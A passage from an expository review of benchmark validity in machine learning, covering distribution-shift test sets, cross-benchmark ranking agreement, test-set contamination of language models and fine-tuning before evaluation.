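Applying the inverse of Φ puts accuracy on the probit scale, where 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1, and 97.7 per cent about 2. On this scale, accuracy is a straight-line function of skill for any test of this kind, so accuracies on two such tests also have a straight-line relationship. If the tests differ only in average difficulty, every model's accuracy on this scale is lower on the harder test by the same amount.

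The published figures fit this well. Recht and colleagues list seven CIFAR-10 models in their main table, with accuracy losses ranging from 2.9 points for the best to 12.5 for the weakest. On the probit scale, all seven losses are between 0.42 and 0.48. The best models lost fewer points mainly because they were near 100 per cent, where a given change in difficulty moves accuracy less. For the eight ImageNet models, the probit losses are between 0.31 and 0.36, and slightly larger for the strongest models than for AlexNet. That difference might reflect mild overfitting or only the crudeness of the probit model, so the evidence against overfitting is a little weaker than the raw points suggest. The results still look far more like an even rise in difficulty than like years of progress on the old pictures alone.

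### Reading questions from four sources

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, Stanford's collection of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase copied from the paragraph, and the usual score, F1, measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer. One new test used Wikipedia again, and the other three used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The team kept the original instructions and interface, so the new tests differ from each other almost only in the text, whereas other question-answering benchmarks also differ from SQuAD in their questions and annotators. They reran more than 100 leaderboard models exactly as submitted, and answered about 1,000 questions per test themselves for a human comparison.

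| New test | Average fall for models (F1 points) | Fall for people (F1 points) | Gain on the new test per point gained on SQuAD | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight-line fit on the old scores accounts for. Bowman and Dahl limited their claim to one domain, so of the four tests, only the Wikipedia one clearly falls under it. On that test, scores barely changed and models gained almost as much as they did on SQuAD, which strongly supports the claim. On the other three, which the claim doesn't cover, models gained at least as much as on SQuAD.

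People's scores fell about as much on new Wikipedia questions as on Reddit or Amazon ones, so little of their drop on Reddit and Amazon can come from the unfamiliar text. The models' drop, however, came mostly from the text. Miller and colleagues found that answer types, sentence structure and the reasoning the questions required explained very little of it.

High correlations, such as the R² of 0.89, were also little help in choosing between the top two models. XLNet led on SQuAD, 0.2 points ahead of a variant called XLNet-123, but on Amazon reviews it came fifth, 4.0 points behind the variant. On the New York Times test, its scores fell by nearly 10 points on F1 and 40 points on exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right phrase. Many of its answers there probably contained the right words but started or ended in the wrong place.

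Delphi, which was trained on several question-answering datasets, did much better on the Reddit and Amazon test sets than its SQuAD score predicted, and it beat every model trained only on SQuAD on both. Many other models trained on extra data scored about as well as their SQuAD scores predicted.

### How far the straight line extends

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether such regular patterns occur more widely. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data like the training data with their accuracy on data that differed from it. Across 219 models, a straight line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on its rebuilt test, both on the probit scale, accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation. The figure was 99.1 per cent between CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but includes pictures from another source,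 and 98.4 per cent for satellite photographs from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks, and in the cases examined closely, training a model for longer moved it along the line.

This regularity is surprising, because standard theory guarantees only that a model's accuracy on two datasets can't differ by more than some measure of the distance between the datasets. Within that limit, models could scatter in any pattern, and in some tests they do scatter. In photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, the line accounted for 88 per cent of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54 per cent among models trained from scratch. The worst case was Camelyon17, in which models look for breast cancer in tissue slides from hospitals that stain and photograph them differently. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy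 on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested ten copies of one network on Camelyon17. ("ID" and "OOD" mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or data like and unlike the training data.) The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training, and the researchers retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern became obvious when they also trained classifiers to rely on features as different from each other as possible. As accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new one first rose, then fell. They found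 inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

A feature that helps on one set of data and misleads on the other can produce this. Suppose one collection of pictures shows boats against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against grey ones, and a second does the reverse. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the first and the worse on the second. Measurement theory allows for this case, in which the test-specific parts are opposed. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows, through theoretical analysis and experiments, that wrong labels and irrelevant features in the data can reverse the line in the same way.

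Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because of how they chose models. The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled all ten copies and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. The remaining models had similar scores on the old data but widely varying scores on the new data. A positive correlation across different designs can therefore hide a negative one among versions of a single design. Anyone who picks a version by its score on familiar data may pick one that does poorly on new data, even if designs that score higher on one generally score higher on the other.

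These examples don't strictly contradict Bowman and Dahl's claim, since slides from a differently equipped hospital arguably belong to another domain. But they do limit what a straight line on a rebuilt test can show. Closely following the original procedure usually reproduces the test's misleading cues, so relying on a feature like the blue background would raise scores on both tests without anyone noticing.

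### Changing the labels or the classes

A known fault in ImageNet's design is that each picture gets a single label, although Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the pictures have several plausible labels. A new test built the same way has the same fault, so it cannot show how much the fault affects results.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) kept ImageNet's images but replaced their labels. Accuracy on the old labels was closely related to accuracy on the new ones among the weaker half of the models tested, but less so among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. For models that good, further gains on the original labels may partly reflect learning those labels' quirks.

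Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) objected that earlier re-creations of ImageNet kept some combination of its pictures, sources, classes and annotation method, and tested only models trained on ImageNet. Any of these could explain why rankings held. Their dataset, ImageNot, keeps ImageNet's format of 1,000 classes with 1,000 examples each but changes nearly everything else. The classes do not overlap with ImageNet's, and the pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. Software chose the pictures by comparing each caption with a dictionary definition of the class, and nobody checked the labels. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97 per cent of the time.

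They then trained nine landmark designs, ranging from AlexNet to recent networks, from scratch on ImageNot. Since they already knew the ImageNet ranking, they could have kept tuning a design until it ranked the same on ImageNot. To prevent this, they fixed in advance how much tuning each design would get.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ran from about 40 to 60 per cent on ImageNot, compared with 57 to 85 on ImageNet. The best design beat AlexNet by 28 points on ImageNet and about 20 on ImageNot, but on both it was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided every accuracy by AlexNet's, the figures for the two datasets correlated at 0.99, with a slope of 1.01, so improvements transferred in proportion. The ranking also held despite far noisier labels, which suggests that label errors do little harm to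 a comparison when they affect every model alike.

This is the strongest result for transfer among these experiments, because the two datasets share so little, but it concerns designs and not trained models. In Schlangen's terms, it confirms that a learning method which works on one dataset works when trained afresh on another. It does not show that a network trained on ImageNet would do well on ImageNot, whose classes it has never seen. The nine designs also span about a decade of progress, and a range that wide makes a high correlation more likely. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the margins of error overlapped for most of the best ones. Both ImageNet and ImageNot require one label out of 1,000 and are scored by the number of correct answers, so the result does not show whether performance would transfer to an image recognition test in another format.

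Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar distinction in their review of the ImageNet evidence. They accept that better models on ImageNet tend to be better on other image-classification benchmarks, but reject the conclusion that a model's error rate will be similar across them.

### When models have seen the answers

Language models are also prone to contamination, where test questions and answers appear in the web text they learn from. This problem hardly arose in the ImageNet experiments. It differs from the slow tuning that worried Recht and colleagues because a model can memorise answers directly, and because some developers may let in much more test material than others.

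Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, rebuilt GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems, all written by people and kept private. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8k, then checked the match in three ways. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older language models, trained only on text from before GSM8k came out, did about equally well on both sets.

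Because Zhang and colleagues had controlled difficulty so well, they could interpret a fall in accuracy more confidently than the ImageNet team. Accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent among the models they tested in 2024. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time hardly changed, and some did slightly better. A general rise in difficulty would not produce this pattern. Accuracy also tended to fall further in models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems word for word (rank correlation 0.6). This supports contamination as a cause but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

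Even the affected models had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2 scored 6 per cent lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall. Zhang and colleagues doubted that its developers had kept the test out of only this model's training data. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

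*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) controlled how many times test problems leaked into training data. It trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. It then tested the models on reworded problems and on problems with the same wording but different numbers. The leaked copies could raise scores on the original test by a large amount, but they gave no advantage on either altered version, at any model size or number of copies. These models had at most 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so they probably had little mathematical ability to apply to the altered problems. Larger models may also gain some skill from the leaked problems.

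*CoEval* (2026) gives a small example that separates memorisation from a difference in difficulty. A model trained to memorise 200 public science questions scored 100 per cent on them and 74 per cent on fresh questions of the same kind, a gap of 26 points. The clean base model scored 62.5 and 53 per cent, a gap of about 10 points, which suggests that the fresh questions were harder. Subtracting this gap leaves about 16 points for memorisation. The estimate is rough because there were only 100 fresh questions. Any rebuilt test still needs a comparison with a clean model, since without one the full 26 points would have been attributed to memorisation here.

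Contamination inflates scores, but it changes rankings only if it helps some models more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared each model's results on original questions with its results on paraphrases of them, and checked this method on 74 models deliberately contaminated or kept clean for the purpose. Among 47 publicly released models, the advantage on the original wording was largely uniform, so rankings seldom changed.

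*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), however, found that on 20 benchmarks, some recent base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

Part of this disagreement may come from the correction, which gives no credit for leaked items. This assumes that a model would have failed all of them without the leak, and Phi-2's results on GSM1k suggest that this is too harsh. Replacing the leaked items with new ones of equal difficulty would be a better test. But the two sets of models also differ, and contamination can be fairly even across 47 older releases and still give a few newer ones an undeserved lead.

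## Experiments that train every model for every test

When researchers compare finished models on two tests, the results depend partly on how well each model's training happened to suit each test. Researchers can remove most of that influence by training every model separately for every test, on that test's own training set. Salaudeen and Hardt did this with nine designs and two image datasets. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) did it with 32 benchmarks and 20 methods of building a question-answering model, published between 2016 and 2020. In language research, their experiment is the most direct test of Bowman and Dahl's claim.

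### Approaches and trained systems

Liu and colleagues distinguish a modelling approach from a system. An approach is a network design plus a training procedure, and a system is the network with fixed parameters that an approach produces from a training set. For example, BERT with a procedure for learning from questions and answers is an approach, and the network produced by training it on SQuAD is a system. A system trained only on SQuAD does badly on quite different benchmarks, but its approach may still work well on them after retraining on their data. The prediction that an approach will work well on other benchmarks after retraining is the weaker of the two that Schlangen separated.

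For two benchmarks B1 and B2, let P1 be an approach's score when it trains and tests on B1, and P2 its score when it trains and tests on B2. The "concurrence" of the two benchmarks is then

concurrence(B1, B2) = correlation of P1 and P2 across all approaches

Scores are the percentage of answers that match a reference answer exactly. Liu and colleagues calculated Pearson's r and Kendall's tau, and treated a tau above 0.8 as a rough sign of high concurrence. They ran each approach on each benchmark with the training settings that suited SQuAD and with five more settings chosen at random, for a total of 3,840 runs.

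Six of the benchmarks consist of questions that people wrote about natural text, but the benchmarks differ a good deal. SQuAD's writers could see the Wikipedia passage, so their questions often reuse its words. NewsQA's writers saw only a bullet-point summary of a news story. The questions in NaturalQuestions come from search logs. HotpotQA requires a model to combine several facts, and DROP requires reasoning with numbers. Paid workers wrote QAMR's questions, as they did SQuAD's, about who did what to whom in Wikipedia text.

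Ten of the approaches start from a network such as BERT, already trained on a large amount of general text, and the other ten, which are older, do not. The table gives Kendall's tau between SQuAD and each of the other benchmarks. The last two columns give tau for each group separately, calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark compared with SQuAD | All 20 approaches | 10 older approaches | 10 pretrained approaches |
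|---|---|---|---|
| QAMR | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| NewsQA | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| DROP | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Across the 15 pairs of the six benchmarks, tau averages 0.84 and is lowest, at 0.69, between NaturalQuestions and DROP. Liu and colleagues concluded that the improvements of those years largely held across benchmarks, although researchers had focused on very few of them.

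The figures for all 20 approaches somewhat overstate the agreement between benchmarks. Every pretrained approach beats every older one on SQuAD, and almost always does on the other five benchmarks. Of the 190 pairs of approaches, 100 match an older one with a pretrained one, so tau would average about 0.53 even if the order within each group were random. The separate columns for each group are a harder test, because the approaches in each group span only about eight points on SQuAD. The order of the pretrained approaches still agrees well with their order on SQuAD. The order of the older ones agrees less consistently, and only loosely on NaturalQuestions.

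SQuAD and QAMR come closest to sharing a task and domain, as Bowman and Dahl's claim requires, and they also agree best, with only six of the 190 pairs of approaches in a different order. But one of those six is hard to reconcile with the claim, because QANet beat DocumentReader by 2.8 points on SQuAD, a clear gain on a test of about 10,000 questions, and lost to it by 2.7 points on QAMR. The training settings could explain this reversal, since Liu and colleagues could not tune every approach for every benchmark and acknowledged that SQuAD's settings may suit some approaches better than others.

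The size of the gains varied more across benchmarks than the ranking of the approaches did. The large version of ALBERT, the strongest approach on SQuAD, was more accurate than RaSoR, the weakest, by 24 points on SQuAD, 27 on DROP, 16 on NewsQA and 13 on NaturalQuestions. The base version of BERT, a famous improvement on older approaches, beat the best of them, MnemonicReader, by 8.4 points on SQuAD but trailed it by 4.4 on DROP.

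The choice of approaches also creates a selection effect that more benchmarks would not remove. Researchers originally tested all 20 approaches on SQuAD, and an idea that helped on NewsQA but hurt on SQuAD would probably not have become well known. The experiment therefore shows that what worked on SQuAD tended to work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether researchers who had concentrated on another benchmark would have found the same approaches.

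Rankings stayed similar after large cuts in training data. Tau with the full benchmark was 0.94 when models were trained on 20,000 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, 0.87 with 10,000 and 0.77 with 1,000. With 1,000 questions, the scores changed drastically (QANet's dropped from 72 per cent to 7), so a ranking can carry over between two versions of a test even when the same approach does well on one and very poorly on the other.

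### Where agreement broke down

The clearest failure was bAbI, a set of tasks about short stories that a program generates from a simulated world, such as "Mary went to the bathroom. John moved to the hallway." Liu and colleagues used 11 of the 20 tasks, with 900 training questions each. Most approaches scored either close to 100 per cent or close to chance. On the simplest task, 18 of the 20 approaches scored exactly 100, so it could not rank them. A harder task asks where an object was before its present place. BiDAF++ scored 100 per cent on it and the large version of SpanBERT scored 9, although SpanBERT was second on SQuAD and BiDAF++ seventeenth. With ten times as much training data, nearly every approach solved nearly every task, so the scores still could not rank them well. These results are only weak evidence against Bowman and Dahl, because toy stories are a different domain from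 natural text and many of the tasks were saturated.

Other failures came from fill-in-the-blank tests, which software can produce by deleting words from existing text. Several of these tests agreed well with SQuAD. The Children's Book Test, for example, reached a tau of 0.85 when the missing word was a common noun and 0.88 when it was a name. But Liu and colleagues singled out two with lower agreement, CNN (0.82 with SQuAD and 0.76 with NewsQA) and ReCoRD (0.79 with SQuAD).

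Liu and colleagues traced part of CNN's disagreement with SQuAD to two versions of DocumentReader. CNN is built from news stories and replaces each name with a numbered marker, so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. DocumentReader's original code turns any word outside a fixed vocabulary into a single "unknown" symbol. This does little harm on SQuAD, but on CNN it makes the possible answers indistinguishable. Liu and colleagues repaired the code, but the two versions still finished last, perhaps because their designers had adapted other features to SQuAD as well. The two versions show how an improvement can depend on one dataset, but they explain only a small part of the disagreement. Without them, the published scores give a tau of 0.83 between CNN and SQuAD instead of 0.82.

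ReCoRD's makers had removed every question that an older model called SAN could answer, the kind of filtering that Bowman and Dahl opposed. SAN scores 76 per cent on SQuAD, which is higher than all ten older approaches in the experiment and lower than all ten pretrained ones. Tau between ReCoRD and SQuAD is 0.82 among the pretrained approaches but only 0.29 among the older ones. Liu and colleagues suggested that the filter had left mostly questions that older approaches couldn't handle. That probably explains the older approaches' very low scores on ReCoRD, all below 40 per cent. It may not fully explain their ranking there, which agrees better with their ranking on NaturalQuestions (tau of 0.60) than their SQuAD ranking does (0.42).

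### Agreement with a test that contains no real text

Liu and colleagues then asked how little a benchmark needs in order to agree with SQuAD. Each passage was 150 randomly chosen words. To make a question, they copied up to ten words on either side of a chosen word, removed the chosen word, swapped some of the others for words of similar meaning, shuffled them slightly and dropped a fifth of them. The model had to find the missing word. This task hardly resembles reading, yet among the ten older approaches its tau with SQuAD was 0.78, the same as QAMR's and higher than that of any other human-written benchmark in the table.

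Among the pretrained approaches, the agreement disappeared (tau was −0.24). Four of them scored below 1 per cent, about the score expected from picking one of the 150 words at random, so their training had probably failed completely. Replacing the random words with real Wikipedia paragraphs did not restore the agreement. Someone who had only the older approaches to test would have had good reason to trust this benchmark as a substitute for SQuAD, but would have been badly misled when using it to compare the pretrained ones.

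A more elaborate synthetic test agreed with SQuAD in both groups. Liu and colleagues built it from Wikidata, a public database of facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object. To make a "passage", they took 50 connected facts, wrote out each one using randomly chosen alternative names, and strung them together. Each question is one of those facts with a part missing, often reworded. For example, the fact that Mae Jemison was born in Decatur became "Human XXXXX The River City", to which the answer is "birthplace". Tau with SQuAD is about 0.86 across all 20 approaches, 0.78 among the older ones and 0.82 among the pretrained ones. SQuAD therefore agrees slightly more closely with this test than with NaturalQuestions, and clearly more closely than with DROP, both of which contain real questions about real text.

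In measurement theory, two tests can agree without measuring the property they claim to measure, and this is a concrete case. Liu and colleagues think the database test works because it rewards a skill that real reading also needs, which is recognising that different words can refer to the same thing or to a broader category. When they removed the alternative names, all approaches scored almost perfectly. A developer could have chosen among these 20 approaches about as well with this test as with NaturalQuestions. But a perfect score would not show that a system can understand an English sentence, because the test contains hardly any. Its high agreement with SQuAD is therefore not enough to make it a valid test of reading.

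The same doubt applies to agreement among the human-written benchmarks. HotpotQA and SQuAD rank the 20 approaches almost identically, although HotpotQA is meant to test whether a model can combine several facts. Liu and colleagues suggest that nearly all the benchmarks may depend on working out who did what to whom, in which case HotpotQA does not measure much beyond what SQuAD does. Alternatively, approaches that get better at this may also happen to get better at other things. HotpotQA would then measure an additional skill, but the results from these approaches could not show it.

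### Language models that arrive unequally prepared

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, every approach got the same training questions for each benchmark. Researchers now mostly test finished language models without further training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) call this direct evaluation in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. (They are not the team that rebuilt GSM8k.) Developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret, so one model may have been trained on thousands of questions of a given type and another on hardly any.

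A developer who adds many multiple-choice science questions to the training data has a legitimate reason to do so, but the resulting model may beat a rival on a science benchmark because it knows the format better. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it needn't involve any leaked questions, and they do not regard it as misconduct. They proposed fine-tuning every model before testing it, by briefly continuing its training on the same examples of the task. In most of the cases they examined where an ability seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew, the sudden emergence disappeared after this adjustment.

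Zhang and colleagues used this remedy to test whether benchmarks agree. They chose 61 models from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark, making five passes through the training examples at each of three learning rates. For each pair, they kept the version that did best on separate validation questions and scored it on the test questions, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added parameters. The table shows the average tau between benchmarks before and after this training.

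| Pairs of benchmarks | Direct evaluation | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Within language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Within commonsense reasoning | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Within question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Within physics, biology and chemistry | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Within mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Within medicine | 0.62 | 0.80 |

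Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 24 per cent of pairs of models in opposite orders, and a tau of 0.76 means that they do so for about 12 per cent. The range of models was the same in both columns, so it cannot explain the rise, though it helps make both figures high. NQ-Open changed most. It asks for written answers to general-knowledge questions, while most of the other benchmarks offer a fixed choice. Under direct evaluation, its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with that of WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

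The choice of benchmarks may have affected the results. Zhang and colleagues dropped five because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve on them with training, and equal training might have raised agreement less on those. They dropped a sixth, PAWS, because its direct ranking correlated negatively with nearly all the others, which they attributed to an odd prompt. Dropping it makes direct evaluation look better. They left out seven more, including ReCoRD and bAbI, because these require models to generate text, which takes a lot of compute and is too hard for the smallest models.

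The common order seems to exist in base models before any fine-tuning, rather than being created by putting every model through the same training procedure. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia, arXiv and StackExchange that was written in 2025, after the models came out. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, but the measure is less useful for them because instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while improving its benchmark scores.

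After equal training, benchmarks within a category agree much more closely, but there is still little evidence that most categories measure distinct abilities. The simple average of the six within-category figures rises from 0.61 to 0.79, and the average between categories rises about as much, from 0.56 to 0.75. After training, question-answering benchmarks agree almost as well with medical ones (0.81) as with each other (0.83). Mathematics is a partial exception, since its two benchmarks agree at 0.84 with each other and at 0.66 to 0.77 with the other categories.

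Training on a benchmark's own examples can also teach models to exploit its flaws. Fine-tuning 61 models on MNLI, one of the 24 benchmarks, gives each an equal chance to learn MNLI's word-overlap shortcut. Their MNLI ranking may therefore agree better with their rankings on other benchmarks without being a better measure of inference.

### Practising on the test questions

Training every model equally for a test requires suitable training data, which many newer benchmarks lack. The choice of data also affects the scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained a small math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection was used.

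Their alternative, published in March 2026, needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model is first trained on the known question until it has learned the expected format. It is then trained on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It generates 32 responses to each question, and the training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that give it.

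Wang and Heckel tried this on two benchmarks of mathematical word problems, GSM8K, where models give the answer itself, and MathQA, where they give the letter of an option. Their models came from the Qwen, Hunyuan, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. Training raised the rank correlation between the two benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91. (These are values of rho, so they are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' tau values of 0.55 and 0.84 for the same benchmarks.) GSM8K and a variant with the same answer format agreed closely both before and after training. This suggests that much of the original disagreement with MathQA was a method effect caused by the answer format.

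The models practise on test questions without seeing the answers. When Wang and Heckel let a group of models practise on only half of the 500 competition problems, accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. The first stage was essential on less familiar material. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a model that skipped it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93 per cent of its responses, because the reward required only that its responses agree with one another. The method is unsuitable for tasks such as writing code, where correct responses needn't look alike. In Wang and Heckel's one comparison of running times, the method took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

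Several teams had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematical reasoning, and their versions scored on average 27 points higher than the original in published results. After Wang and Heckel's training, this gap almost vanished, although a version that had learned from the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead. They infer that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. This conclusion is less secure than the one about rankings. Many of the fine-tuned versions had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so Wang and Heckel gave the original model some of the treatment whose benefit they wanted to measure. The gap would also shrink if that treatment improved the original model's reasoning.

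### What a model could learn and what it does now

When every model gets the same training before a test, the scores measure how well each model does after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call "model potential", instead of how well it does as released. But for people who use the released version without further training, a model that needs a few thousand practice questions first is worse than one that doesn't.

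Zhang and colleagues accept that direct evaluation is the right way to judge whether a model is ready for use, and in the conference paper they describe their method as a complement to it. In another version of the abstract, they also recommend making their method a default part of benchmarking. They give three reasons why choosing a benchmark close to the intended application is not enough. First, benchmarks meant to test the same skill give contradictory results under direct evaluation. Second, no benchmark matches an application exactly, so its results still have to carry over to something new. Third, people often adapt a model before they use it.

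The third reason is convincing for those who adapt their models, such as a company choosing a base model to train on its own documents. The first two show that direct rankings are unreliable guides to other tasks. That is a problem for someone who wants to use a model unchanged, but ranking models by potential does not solve it, because the top model may do poorly until someone trains it. Many commercial developers also make fine-tuning difficult, so outsiders often cannot measure their models' potential, which Zhang and colleagues blame on the developers.

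*The Magic Correlations* (2026) provides independent evidence that the two quantities can differ. It compares language models' scores before and after supervised fine-tuning. On WiC and on MultiRC, a reading test, the correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning was below 0.3 at every model size, and sometimes negative.

Whether these results support Bowman and Dahl's claim depends largely on which of the two quantities a benchmark is supposed to measure. Rankings by potential transfer fairly well across these 24 benchmarks, even between different subjects, but rankings by what released models can do transfer much less well. A defender of the claim can reply that direct scores partly reflect practice with a particular format, so the benchmarks are not fully valid tests of reading or mathematics. Wang and Heckel's results for GSM8K and MathQA support that reply.

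Both training experiments compare models that differ widely in size and design. Developers often face a narrower choice, such as which mixture of text to train the next version on. *The Magic Correlations* examined changes of this kind and found that they could move accuracy in opposite directions on benchmarks in the same category. Its measure of how consistently accuracy moved across a category's benchmarks was negative for the commonsense and semantic categories at both model sizes tested. A mixture that raised accuracy on one commonsense benchmark therefore tended to lower it on others, even though such benchmarks rank finished models in broadly similar orders.

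## Agreement in published results and its dependence on the models compared

Few evaluators can train 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks, so they usually check whether two benchmarks agree by correlating the scores of models already tested on both. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. Researchers take a high correlation with an established benchmark as evidence that a new one measures the same ability, or that a cheaper version can replace an expensive one, and a low correlation as evidence that the new benchmark measures something the old ones miss.

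Perlitz and colleagues gathered results up to January 2024 for more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models. None of those models is current, so the individual correlations are mostly of historical interest. The study is still useful because it measured how much agreement between benchmarks depends on choices that analysts usually make without comment. A later version, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

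### The reference benchmark and the correlation measure

The first choice is which established benchmark to compare with. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between two answers. MT-Bench has a language model grade short conversations, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The table gives Kendall's tau between each of these three and four other general benchmarks, with 20 randomly sampled models for each pair.

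| Benchmark | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca v2 (following instructions) | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (average of six tests) | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| AGI Eval (problem-solving) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult text tasks) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The agreement reported for Alpaca v2 could have been 0.82 or 0.57, depending on which of two conversation benchmarks it was compared with. The Open LLM Leaderboard and Chatbot Arena rank about a third of model pairs in opposite orders. Some of the higher agreement figures are less impressive than they look. For example, the agreement of 0.81 between MMLU and the Open LLM Leaderboard is partly MMLU's agreement with itself, because MMLU is one of the leaderboard's six tests.

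Some of this variation must come from differences in the models compared, although Perlitz and colleagues attribute it to the reference benchmark. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench have a tau of 0.87, which means that they order 6.5 per cent of model pairs differently. Chatbot Arena and Alpaca v2 order 9 per cent differently. Whenever Alpaca v2 and MT-Bench disagree about a pair, one of them must also disagree with Chatbot Arena about it. On a single set of models without ties, they could therefore disagree on at most 15.5 per cent of pairs, which would give a tau of at least 0.69. Ties aside, the reported tau of 0.57 between Alpaca v2 and MT-Bench is possible only if the three figures do not all come from the same set of models. By the same argument, with MMLU as the intermediate benchmark, tau between the Open LLM Leaderboard and Chatbot Arena could not be below 0.57 on a common set.

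Whether two benchmarks count as agreeing also depends on the correlation measure. Researchers have applied the same threshold, often 0.7 or 0.8, to both Pearson's r and Kendall's tau, but r is usually higher. Perlitz and colleagues found that r was roughly 0.86 × tau + 0.21 across all pairs of benchmarks. A pair with an r of 0.8 would therefore have a tau of about 0.69, and would meet a threshold of 0.8 on r but not on tau. This gap comes largely from how the two measures are defined. If scores follow a normal distribution, r equals sin(π × tau / 2), which is about 0.2 higher than tau for any tau between 0.4 and 0.7.

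### The range of models

The rank correlation (tau) between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models were compared. Small sets of models gave the least reliable values, and for the smallest sets the standard deviation of tau across random draws was close to 0.25.

Benchmarks also agree less when the models compared are similar in strength. Perlitz and colleagues compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in third to seventh place. For the same number of models, tau was lower among neighbours, and the difference grew as the sets shrank. Under measurement theory, agreement should fall in this way when the range of ability narrows. Among neighbours, tau was just below 0.5 for the weakest models, under 0.2 in the middle of the ranking and around 0.3 at the top. A tau of 0.3 means that two benchmarks put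 35 per cent of pairs in opposite orders. The benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models.

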